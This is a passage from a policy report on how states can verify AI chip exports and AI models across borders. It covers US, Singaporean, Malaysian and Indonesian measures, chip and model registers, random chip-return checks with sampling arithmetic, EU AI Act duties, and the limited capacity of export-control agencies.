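The day after BIS announced the rule, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to facilitate American checks on companies there. The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that he also said Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, though it acts against companies that break its own laws or use the country to evade controls. The two governments then agreed to work out practical arrangements for continued access to American technology. Jacob Helberg,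 a senior State Department official, praised Singapore's cooperation in The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, but said that "knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question," the other half being who can use it from abroad.

Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only about 1% of the chips are used there, according to statistics from 2025. Most of the rest went straight to other countries, so an official who used Nvidia's sales by billing country to locate chips would place far too many of them in Singapore. Responding to the figures, Wong said his government knew exactly how data centres in Singapore deployed the chips.

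In June 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspected Megaspeed on site. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Singapore authorities had been investigating it and other companies since February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers. The two states looked at Megaspeed separately for about four months. According to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, the Singapore authorities learned of BIS's interest only around June, when BIS asked to make its visit.

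Singapore then asked the United States for help with Megaspeed's declarations about where its servers had gone. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said her government wanted information from Supermicro, which it believed was involved in the transactions, but received very little. The Straits Times' *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* reports that the home affairs ministry also said the US Justice Department and FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests. Teo declined to speculate about their reasons and said law enforcement agencies often have grounds for withholding information.

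This is Singapore's account, and American prosecutors may have been protecting their own case. But it is probably the closest real example of what the ministry is considering. Singapore, as the destination state, asked the United States for facts about servers made by an American company. American officials had the legal power to obtain such facts and a strong interest of their own in Megaspeed, yet Singapore says it got little. A ministry whose request did not interest American investigators could hardly expect to do better, unless an agreement obliged them to answer.

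### Malaysia's permit and its missing list

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin, or moving them through the country, needed a permit under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act. Malaysian officials enforce this rule, though it serves an American aim. "American origin" presumably means designed by an American company or subject to American law, since customs would treat an H200 as Taiwanese.

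The permit covers chips leaving Malaysia, but the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026 that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). He asked the United States for a list of importers so that officials could record them in a public registry and monitor whether the equipment was later shipped elsewhere.

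Without such a list, the permit mainly catches companies that apply for one. To catch a smuggler who doesn't apply, customs officers have to intercept the shipment, or somebody has to notice that a data centre has fewer chips than it imported, which requires a record of how many it imported. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said the government had not approved the shipments in question. That may well be true, but it could simply be because nobody told the government about them.

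The United States could supply part of the list. The first monthly reports under the November rule, covering that month's shipments to American companies, were probably due the day Johari spoke. Licence applications will identify other buyers from now on. But chips that arrived earlier through small resellers may not appear in either the reports or the applications, and the US government might not want to share records that reveal American companies' customers.

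Malaysia has been more willing than Singapore to enforce American decisions directly. It says it will comply with the new rules and has promised to tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to firms on the American blacklist. But the United States listed three entities as Malaysian, and Malaysia says only two of them are. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government is investigating the alleged re-exports and plans to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicates its requirements.

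This cooperation also has a limit. In separate negotiations over chips made in Malaysia, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he could accept a condition that American companies export those chips only to the United States. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would not accept rules that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Malaysia is roughly in the position of the mixed buyer described earlier and would like to keep doing business with both sides.

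### Indonesia's mixed signals

Indonesia chose dialogue as well. CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* reports that the government offered technical talks about how the rule would apply. *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) describes three steps that the country's digital ministry later announced: agreeing on a common position among ministries, strengthening law enforcement and oversight of data centres, and talking to the United States about licensing. The ministry is asking data-centre operators to know who their customers are and what they use the computing for. Checking use goes beyond the ownership checks in the American rule, although as reported it is closer to encouragement than to a legal duty.

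M Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at CSIS Indonesia, suggested that the government also examine its import data to find out how many AI chips had entered the country, which sectors used them and where. That would give Indonesia roughly the information Malaysia is requesting from Washington, at least for chips that importers declared properly.

A dispute over one inspection shows how uncertain second-hand checks can be. The FBI asked Indonesian police to investigate Megaspeed's local subsidiary. According to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026), The Straits Times reported that police had searched the subsidiary's office earlier in 2026, and a senior official said they had found server racks but no GPUs. The police confirmed the FBI's request but said they hadn't yet searched anything in the case. Empty racks would be important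 evidence of diversion, but the public accounts don't establish whether the search took place.

### End-use visits in China

The United States and China have had an understanding about end-use visits since 2004, when the US Commerce Department and China's commerce ministry exchanged letters. American officials choose which exports to check. The Chinese ministry arranges the visits and sends its own officials along, and the company shows the visitors the goods. China therefore controls when each visit happens, which gives a dishonest company time to prepare.

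The host government can also block a check by doing nothing. After long delays to checks in China, BIS introduced a policy for such cases in October 2022. If the government still hasn't allowed a check 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS moves to put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to the company more difficult. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS moves to put the company on the stricter Entity List.

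The penalty falls on the company, although its government caused the delay. This seems unfair to a company that would have welcomed the inspectors, but it gives the company a reason to lobby its government. In December 2022, BIS removed 25 Chinese parties from the Unverified List after completing checks. That same month it moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing checks. The threat probably worked better on China because Chinese companies still had a lot of American trade to lose, while Russian companies were already under heavy sanctions.

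Visits may become more important if American companies sell more H200-class chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security caps total shipments of each such product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. American officials can check compliance with that cap using the exporter's sales records in the United States. But they would probably have to visit the buyer to learn whether it screens its remote users, and the Chinese officials accompanying them may not share their concern.

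For the ministry, this policy is mainly useful as a model. An importing state could similarly agree in advance on what happens if an origin state fails to answer a question about its chips within 60 days. But a small importer can't punish Nvidia the way BIS can punish a Chinese distributor.

### Testing models together

Governments have done less to share checks on models, and have mostly cooperated by testing models side by side. In April 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes signed a memorandum on developing tests together. That November they published a joint evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. Each institute ran its own tests and shared its findings with the other. A wider network of national institutes has since run joint exercises to compare testing methods.

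This is useful preparation for relying on another state's results, because two institutes that test the same model can discover why their scores differ. But neither government accepted the other's evaluation in place of its own, and neither required an evaluation before the model could go on sale, so there was no approval for the other to recognise.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to recognition in one respect. If the EU has an agreement with a non-EU country, it can authorise assessment bodies there to do certain checks on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices. The EU would then be accepting an approved foreign tester's work, much as EASA accepts some of the FAA's. General-purpose models fall under a separate part of the Act, and this provision doesn't make a foreign government's evaluations of them binding in Europe.

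The ministry might learn something about the model's capabilities from the published results of the British and American tests. To apply those results to the copy in its data centre, it would need to know that the institutes tested the same weights. A developer can change a model between a pre-release test and its release, so the ministry would want the hash of the tested file, or at least a signed statement from the developer that nothing had changed.

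### The arrangements compared

In the table, "origin state" means the United States in every row except the last, where it depends on the model.

| Arrangement | Status | Origin state | Destination state | Companies | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE framework, May 2025 | Agreement | Supports chip exports to approved projects | Promises to prevent diversion | Build and run the data centres | The United States can restrict access to chips |
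| UAE rule, July 2026 | US rule | Approves recipients and keeps an officer in the UAE | Runs its own trade controls and works with BIS | Meet security and compliance conditions | Approval may lapse, and export penalties still apply |
| Saudi partnership and chip approval, November 2025 | Agreement, plus US authorisation | Authorises exports to Humain | Duties mostly unpublished | Humain meets security and reporting requirements | The United States can withhold further licences |
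| Five-country licences, November 2026 | US rule | Reviews licences and each country's cooperation | May improve its companies' chances by cooperating | Apply for licences, or report monthly on sales to American companies | Refused licences or export penalties |
| Data-centre control, November 2026 | US rule | Licenses large-scale access for restricted companies | No formal role | Check customers and keep records | Blocked shipments, penalties or future export restrictions |
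| Malaysian permit, July 2025 | Malaysian rule | No formal role | Licenses chips leaving or crossing the country | Apply for a permit | Penalties under Malaysian law |
| End-use visits in China, 2004 | Agreement | Requests and makes visits | Arranges and accompanies visits | Show the goods to the visitors | The BIS policy on blocked checks may apply |
| Policy on blocked checks, October 2022 | US policy | Waits 60 days, then another 60 | Allows or prevents the visit | Risk a penalty for their government's delay | Unverified List, then Entity List |
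| US and British model tests, 2024 | Agreement | Tests the model and shares findings | Runs its own tests | Give the institutes access voluntarily | No shared penalty |

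## Who must record what: registers of chips and models

Malaysia wants a list of importers, and most of the information it would contain is already recorded. A legal shipment of AI chips produces a long series of records, but several companies and at least two governments hold them, and nobody is required to combine them.

### The papers behind 10,000 chips

Suppose an American server builder sells the ministry's company 1,250 servers containing 10,000 H200s and flies them out of the United States under an export licence. The table lists the main records in roughly chronological order.

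| Record | Who writes it | Who holds it | Which state can most easily demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production records | The foundry and packager | The same firms and, in part, Nvidia | Taiwan |
| Purchase order | The ministry's company | Buyer and seller | Either |
| End-use statement | The ministry's company | The server builder | United States |
| Export licence | BIS, from the seller's application | BIS and the server builder | United States |
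| Commercial invoice | The server builder | Buyer and seller | Either |
| Export filing | The server builder or its freight forwarder | Three US agencies | United States |
| Air waybill | The carrier or forwarder | The carrier, buyer and seller | Either |
| Import declaration | The company or its customs broker | Customs in the ministry's country | Destination state |
| Receiving log | The company's warehouse staff | The company | Destination state |
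| Inventory log | The data centre's technicians | The company | Destination state |

The export filing is probably the most useful of these to American officials. The exporter or its forwarder must submit the shipment's details electronically before the goods leave, and receives a transaction number as proof of filing. Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS, the Census Bureau and the US customs agency can all see the filings, but that the government doesn't publish them. The ministry would have to ask the US government for a copy or take the same facts from the company's invoice.

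Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through these documents. A checker would first compare the parties, quantities and destinations on the invoice, purchase order and end-use statement with those on the licence. The checker would then compare the licence application with the waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the receiving log to see whether the goods moved as declared. BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor could do this, and language models could do much of the reading.

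They still rate the method's effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. Agreement among the documents is weaker evidence than it looks, since people copy most of the figures from one document to the next. If the server builder puts 10,000 chips on the invoice, the forwarder will probably put 10,000 in the export filing without opening a box. The only people at the destination who are likely to have seen the servers are the warehouse staff and technicians, who work for the company the ministry is trying to check.

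Only the inventory log shows what is in the building today, but BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require one, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. The ministry's government could require the log under its own law, and the ministry's two engineers could check a sample of the entries against what is in the racks.

### The resale of 1,000 chips

Suppose the company then sells 125 of the servers, containing 1,000 chips, to a reseller in a neighbouring country. The sale produces a new invoice and waybill, an export declaration in the ministry's country and an import declaration in the neighbour's. It doesn't produce a new filing in the American system, which covers shipments from the United States. If the re-export needs an American licence, an honest seller will apply for one and BIS will learn of the sale. If no licence is needed, BIS's records will still show 10,000 chips at the original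 data centre.

The reseller then sells 400 of the chips to a firm in its own city. The chips don't cross a border, so there is no customs record, and the only evidence may be an invoice held by the two companies. BIS lost track of the chips after the first sale, and the ministry lost track after the second. The neighbouring government knows that 1,000 chips arrived but not who has them.

An American inspector who visited the original data centre would find 9,000 chips, but he couldn't tell from his own records whether the company had sold the rest lawfully or smuggled them to China. The company could show him the invoice, but he couldn't easily confirm it without the reseller's books. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend using document checks only to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. These checks wouldn't cover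 indirect sales like this one.

### The former programme for validated data centres

The United States briefly had a programme that dealt with this problem by restricting resale. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), let foreign data centres apply for advance approval from 2 October 2024. According to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway*, BIS would thoroughly review a data centre, including its physical security and cybersecurity. Suppliers could then ship advanced chips to it without a separate licence for each export.

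In return, the data centre had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. The authorisation let it move chips to another of its own approved sites, but not transfer them to anybody else in the same country. If the ministry's company had been in the programme, the authorisation wouldn't have allowed it to sell 1,000 chips to a local firm. If it had sold them anyway, an honest report would have revealed within about six months that they were gone. But the programme gave the ministry no right to see the reports sent to BIS.

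The remote-access rule of November 2026 removed the programme, as Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) both confirm. A few months earlier, Avellar and Grunewald had cited the programme's inventory logs as a precedent for requiring such logs more widely.

The new rule requires monthly reports on sales to American-owned companies and records of customer checks, but these do not replace a list of the chips in the building. Lawyers disagree about who must file the monthly reports. Morrison Foerster says the exporter must, while Katten says the recipient must.

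### What a chip register would contain

A chip register is a database of chips by serial number, owner and location, which companies update at each transfer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes a chip register the first phase of a proposed Secure Chips Agreement among the United States and its allies. The register would track each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre to its destruction. Producers, sellers and resellers would have to report transfers.

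The ministry's chips would pass through such a register roughly as follows.

1. When a chip is finished, its producer enters the serial number, type and date.
2. Nvidia reports the sale to the server builder, which reports the sale to the ministry's company.
3. The company confirms that the chips have arrived and adds the data centre's address.
4. When it sells 1,000 of them, it reports their serial numbers and the buyer, and the buyer confirms the purchase.
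5. When a chip fails for good, its last owner reports that it has been scrapped.

The second phase of Belfield's plan makes the latest recorded holder responsible if a chip is diverted, so a company that sells chips would have a good reason to report the sale promptly. Belfield doesn't specify that the buyer must confirm the sale, but without that confirmation a company could escape responsibility by naming a buyer who had never heard of the chips.

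Belfield thinks the register could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This seems realistic for the early life of a chip. The number of chips is also manageable, since he and his co-authors estimate that fewer than one chip in 400,000 is among the most advanced. But neither the ministry's company nor the reseller is among the six, so the register would miss the resale and perhaps even the server builder's sale. It would also contain no Huawei chips.

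A register that starts today would also have to cover the chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a catalogue of ways to check compliance with AI treaties, divides the task into two steps. Verifiers first locate the chips, either by monitoring the factories or by having owners declare what they hold and sending inspectors to count it. They then monitor the chips with security cameras or location features built into the chips. Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

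Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a country could spread its chips among small buildings that would be hard to find from outside. But the chips come from very few factories. Scher and Thiergart are mainly worried about a well-resourced government that breaks a treaty, and the register needed to catch such a government is much more demanding than one needed to catch a dishonest reseller.

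Other proposals would use the same information for different purposes. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to run a register to detect smuggling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a global register in a plan to stop anyone from training models with more than an agreed amount of computing. Belfield proposes eventually denying chips to states that don't comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency.

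The ministry could benefit without sharing any of these aims. It could look up the serial numbers in its data centre to check whether Nvidia made chips with those numbers and whether anyone else claims to have them. If the same number appeared at a second site, at least one of the two chips or entries would be false.

### Where to keep the register

The origin state could keep the register, the origin and destination states could each keep one and link the two, or an international body could keep a single register for everyone.

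| | Origin state's register | Two linked national registers | International register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest to start, because few firms supply the chips | Two systems and a common format | A new body, with its own staff and budget |
| Secrecy | The origin state sees every registered site | Each state can keep addresses to itself and share only cross-border transfers | One database holds every member's sites |
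| Who bears the burden | Foreign owners, who report to another country's government | The destination state, which must run its own register | Member states, which share the cost, and firms, which report once |
| The 1,000 resold chips | Visible if the foreign seller reports them | Visible on arrival only if the neighbour joins too | Visible if the neighbour is a member |

An American register would be the quickest to build, since BIS already has power over Nvidia and receives the export filings. Avellar and Grunewald want it to cover re-exports as well, but they concede that this depends on foreign sellers and governments, some of which may not cooperate. Some governments would also object to telling the US government where all their computing power is, especially if their armed forces use it.

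With linked registers, each government would check the other's figures. The American register would show 10,000 chips leaving for the ministry's country, and the ministry's would show how many arrived. If the numbers differed, both governments would ask why. Washington would learn about diversion, while the ministry would find out which chips importers hadn't declared.

Malaysia may be building something like the destination state's half. Its trade minister has asked Washington for the list of buyers and said that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The power figures would provide a rough check on the import figures. An H200 can draw up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts at full load, before cooling. A site that never drew more than 2 megawatts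 couldn't be running them all. But if 1,000 chips went missing, the maximum would fall by only 10%, which the operator could blame on slow business.

In theory, an international register would suit a small importer best, because the importer wouldn't have to build its own or negotiate with each supplier. But it would take the longest to set up, and its membership might be limited. Belfield expects his proposed AI agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. A ministry that also buys Huawei chips would then need another source of records for them. He also acknowledges that importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent a system that made their access to chips conditional, much as some states resent the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

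Linked registers look like the best compromise for this ministry, provided that the main resale markets nearby take part. Each country would still need at least one official to keep the entries up to date, and the ministry has only two engineers to spare.

### Asking for chips back

Somebody also has to check that the chips are at the locations listed in the register. Inspectors could visit, but flights and staff are expensive. Avellar and Grunewald describe a cheaper method, the random return request, in which BIS asks the owner to send in specific chips.

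1. BIS or an accredited auditor draws serial numbers at random from the register.
2. The owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office.
3. Staff there check the chips and their serial numbers and then return them.
4. If a chip is late, missing or shows signs of tampering, BIS investigates or sends an inspector.

How many chips BIS should request depends on the share that might be missing. If a share *d* of the registered chips is gone, each chip drawn has a chance of 1 − *d* of being in place. The chance that all *n* chips in the sample are in place is about (1 − *d*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

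chance of finding at least one missing chip ≈ 1 − (1 − d)^n

For a 95% chance of finding one, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *d*). The table applies this formula to the 10,000 chips registered to the ministry's company.

| Share missing | Chips missing | Requests needed for a 95% chance | Chance with 59 requests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 500 | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 45% |
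| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 6% |

If the company had secretly sold 1,000 chips, 29 requests would probably expose it. To detect a 5% loss, BIS would need about 59 requests whether the register held 10,000 chips or a million, so checking a large register could take little more work than checking a small one. As with the laboratory tests on chips bound for China, a small sample can easily miss a small problem. The formula slightly overstates the number of requests, because BIS wouldn't draw the same chip twice, but even an exact calculation gives about 2,600 requests to find one of ten missing chips.

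Avellar and Grunewald think owners could cope with the requests, since data centres already replace failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. BIS could also lend the owner a chip while it examined the original.

Owners must report scrapped chips, because otherwise BIS might start an investigation over a chip that had simply broken. At the rate given above, the ministry's company would replace about 45 chips a year. If nobody removed them from the register, a sample of 300 chips a year later would have about a 74% chance of including at least one that no longer existed.

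The deadline should stop an owner from retrieving a chip from far away, but a smuggler in Shenzhen could get one to Kuala Lumpur by plane the same day. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring a well-known courier, which makes it harder to hide where a parcel was sent from. This wouldn't help much if somebody carried the chip across the border before calling the courier. Fetching 30 chips at once without attracting attention would be considerably harder than fetching one, though.

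The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. To limit the cost, Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

All this arithmetic assumes that the register is complete. If the company owned 12,000 chips but only 10,000 were registered, BIS could never draw one of the other 2,000. Even if it requested and received every registered chip, it would learn nothing about the unregistered ones.

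Auditors' standard remedy is to pick items from the list and look for them in the warehouse, then pick items in the warehouse and look for them on the list. The ministry could do the second check itself. If its engineers picked 59 chips at random from the racks and found all of them in the register, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the chips in the building were unregistered. To find unregistered chips elsewhere, somebody would have to compare the register with the factories' total output.

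### Registers of models

A chip has one owner and one location at a time, so a register can track it. A model register can list versions and their developers, but it can't track every downloaded copy.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose that each national government keep a register of the most capable models. A developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would include:

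- the developer, and whether the model's weights are open
- the number of parameters and a general description of the architecture
- the computing used for training and any later training
- the amount, type and provenance of the training data
- the hardware used and the security that protects the model
- the model's functions, its test results and how the developer monitors it after release

McKernon and colleagues want developers to register their models, mostly by reporting what they already know. They compare this with existing American registers of food producers, drugs and medical devices, which help officials find the responsible company when something goes wrong. Registration wouldn't be a licence, and the government wouldn't set standards for models to meet.

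Governments would enforce the duty by fining developers a percentage of their annual turnover and by requiring anyone who uses one of these models to verify that it is registered. The ministry's company would then have to check a foreign model's registration before running it, which gives the ministry some influence over a developer with no office in its country.

A national register of models would be more useful to a safety regulator than to the ministry. The officials who run it want to know which powerful models exist and what risks they pose, so McKernon and colleagues would set the threshold for registration above the models that existed in 2024. Developers could also group models into families and keep full information only on the most capable ones, so the register might contain little about the model in the ministry's data centre if it is a smaller version. The register would also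 be confidential, and a foreign ministry might need an agreement with the developer's government to see even that.

The ministry would want each register entry to include a hash so that it could match the entry to the model file on the company's servers. *AI Identification* (2026) proposes using a hash of the weights as the model's official identifier, along with a second code that people can read. A developer could show at set checkpoints that it still has the registered model by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without revealing the data behind it. If the weights changed, software would measure how much the new file differed from the old one, and a large enough difference would require a new registration.

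Measuring how much two model files differ could reduce the problem that even a harmless change produces a new hash, but somebody would have to decide how much difference to allow. The measure compares files, not behaviour. Quantizing a model alters the whole file but perhaps barely affects its answers, while a small, targeted change might remove a safeguard. *AI Identification* therefore describes the comparison as a screening tool. The paper presents a design but does not test it on real models.

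Governments already require simpler registers. *AI Identification* cites the EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems and China's registration of recommendation algorithms, which began with a 2021 regulation. It criticises such schemes for collecting ordinary descriptions that can't be used to verify which model is running.

### What the EU asks of foreign developers

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, to keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, data, computing and test results. The company must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities on request. It must also give information to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training.

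Article 54 also requires developers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place the model on the market there. The representative verifies that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

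Suppose the ministry is in an EU country and the developer is in California. European officials who want to know about the training data can write to the developer's representative, who might be in Dublin. They don't have to ask the American government, which doesn't have to check or certify anything. This is almost the opposite of delegated verification, because the company must answer directly to the EU.

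The arrangement works even if the home state doesn't legally require such records. It also costs governments little, since the developer pays for the paperwork and the representative. A large American company could easily afford this, but a small developer in Kenya might decide not to offer its model in Europe because of the expense.

The EU gives up some access by not involving the home state, which could in principle inspect the original training logs. The representative has only the documents the developer sent it. It can notice that one is missing or contradicts another, but it would struggle to notice that the developer had left a teacher model out of every document.

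The duties are also lighter for many of the open models the ministry's company might download. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights and architecture doesn't need a representative or the technical documentation, but still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations.

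Modified models may involve even less paperwork. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if its extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The firm in country B modified country A's model with about 1% of the original's training computing, so it would normally have no EU documentation duties as a model provider, even though it published the result under its own name.

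## When the responsible state lacks capacity

The argument for relying on the origin state assumes that it has the staff, skill and money to check what it certifies. A state that can't examine chips itself has more reason to accept another state's report, but that report is worth little if the state that issued it can't examine chips either.

### What capacity consists of

Capacity here means the ability to find out whether a claim about a chip or model is true. A state needs several things for this, and may have some without the others:

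- legal power to demand records and enter buildings
- enough staff to use that power
- technical skill, so that the staff recognise what they are looking at
- data systems that tell them where to look
- access to the site, which another government may control

Singapore has capable officials, but they enforce only its own laws, and hiring more customs officers would not change that. It also would not make the United States share information. In *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, home affairs minister Shanmugam told Parliament that the United States had not shared information about any Singaporean involvement in the Super Micro case.

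Malaysia requires a permit to export AI chips but has no list of who imported them. Officials across the region also have to find out who owns the buyers. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes this as difficult because many Chinese technology firms have complex corporate structures.

Public staffing figures for this work in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are scarce, but Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects allow a rough estimate of its needs. If a pair of inspectors visited each project twice a year and spent a week on each visit, including paperwork, the visits would take 234 weeks, so Malaysia would need five or six pairs. Most governments could afford a dozen inspectors but might struggle to find that many who can tell a working accelerator from a convincing dummy.

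### How much BIS can check

The United States has by far the best-documented capacity. Its fiscal years start in October, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.

| BIS | Earlier figure | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total budget | $191 million (fiscal 2023) | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $87 million (fiscal 2025) | $122 million | $301 million |
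| Enforcement staff or positions | 247 (June 2025) | 299 | 669 |
| Officials posted abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 (July 2026) | 65 |

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler (2026) gave the US Congress the enforcement and overseas figures for fiscal 2026 and 2027. Torres Trade Law gives the total budgets for those years. It puts the enforcement part of the request at about $255 million, which differs from Kessler's figure, perhaps because it counts different costs. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* lists what the money would fund, including 290 more enforcement agents and 38 engineers who could assess products and testify in court. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS has no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

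The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that profits from three smuggling cases reported in 2024 exceeded BIS's annual enforcement budget. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) told Congress that violators exploit the agency's limited staff. Both CNAS and BIS wanted Congress to spend more, but the budget figures support their argument.

#### One officer for Southeast Asia

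Dorsey (2025) wrote in *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. This was probably accurate, since an undated list from the Bureau of Industry and Security shows 11 officers in nine cities, with only one in Southeast Asia, in Singapore. Dorsey also counted nine cities, and Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gave a total of 12 officers that month.

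Repeating the claim now would be risky. Kessler's figure of 25 officials abroad is about double the 2025 number, and he did not say where the new officials were posted. Some may be in Southeast Asia, or may not be export control officers.

#### What the officers get through

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That was up from just over 1,400 in 60 countries the year before, according to the findings of a bill on congress.wiki. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the 2025 checks. If there were a dozen of them, each did about 135, or nearly three a week on top of their other work, which leaves little time to open servers.

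BIS handles about 30,500 licence applications a year, but only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before shipment. It therefore decides nearly all applications without visiting the buyer.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers checks related to Russia and Belarus. In these checks, a specialist in the United States picks a suspicious shipment, an officer visits the buyer, and the specialist records a rating for a supervisor to approve. The specialists were searching millions of shipping records largely by hand, with spreadsheets. Each used a different method, with one looking at shipments from the past year and another going back five years. Officers couldn't complete 94 of the 676 checks, for reasons such as uncooperative buyers or buildings they couldn't enter.

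A month later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks in China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports for checks in fiscal 2024, or roughly one in 10,000. Most exports are harmless, so BIS may have selected a larger share of the dangerous ones. The follow-up is more worrying, because of 642 checks that BIS had approved over five years, 99 were still open in its computer system, and nobody had carried out 23 of those. In 13 other cases, specialists had failed to put a company with an unsatisfactory result on the watch list. BIS's managers didn't know about the backlog until the auditors told them, partly because the system can't send reminders.

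The goods covered by the 23 missed checks were worth about $1.75 million, less than one large shipment of AI servers. But the results were getting lost in Washington, so more money for officers abroad wouldn't have solved this problem.

Most of these figures concern checks on where exports are and how buyers use them. To tell the ministry whether its chips are genuine, BIS mainly needs engineers and the right to demand Nvidia's records, so a shortage of officers in Singapore matters little. An agency too small to police its exports can still answer the ministry's question if it has engineers to spare and a reason to lend them.

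### Weak buyers and weak certifiers

Suppose the ministry's two engineers would catch 20 of every 100 false claims about imported chips, while the origin state's inspectors would catch 60. The ministry does better by delegating if the origin state reports more than a third of what it catches. If the engineers would catch only 5, delegating would still be slightly better even if the origin state hid nine-tenths of its findings, because it would report 6.

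This makes delegation most attractive to the states least able to supervise it. A ministry with 20 engineers could test a sample of chips and notice that the certificates were wrong, but one with no engineers would have to wait for somebody else to notice, as airline passengers did with the 737 MAX.

If a transit state's customs officers would catch only 10 false claims in 100, their certificate wouldn't be as good as the ministry's own check, even if they were completely honest. Weak certification may also attract smugglers, because those who can choose a route will prefer a country whose certificates are easy to get and widely accepted. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which lobbies for a larger BIS budget, points out that chip smugglers often work through companies in places with limited enforcement capacity.

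A state's capacity may also vary by item. Taiwan can explain how a wafer was made, but its officials may know nothing about a model that a small local firm fine-tuned. The ministry should therefore assess whether the certifier can answer a particular question instead of trusting or distrusting a country as a whole.

#### Testing models in poorer countries

Most of the evidence on lower-income states concerns models. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 people who assess AI systems in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. They described shortages of time, skills, money and computing power. Access to a closed model through its developer's paid interface can cost a tester thousands of dollars. Dias cites a study which found that the United States has 75% of the world's AI chip clusters and China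 15%, and that only 33 countries host data centres able to train or run AI models.

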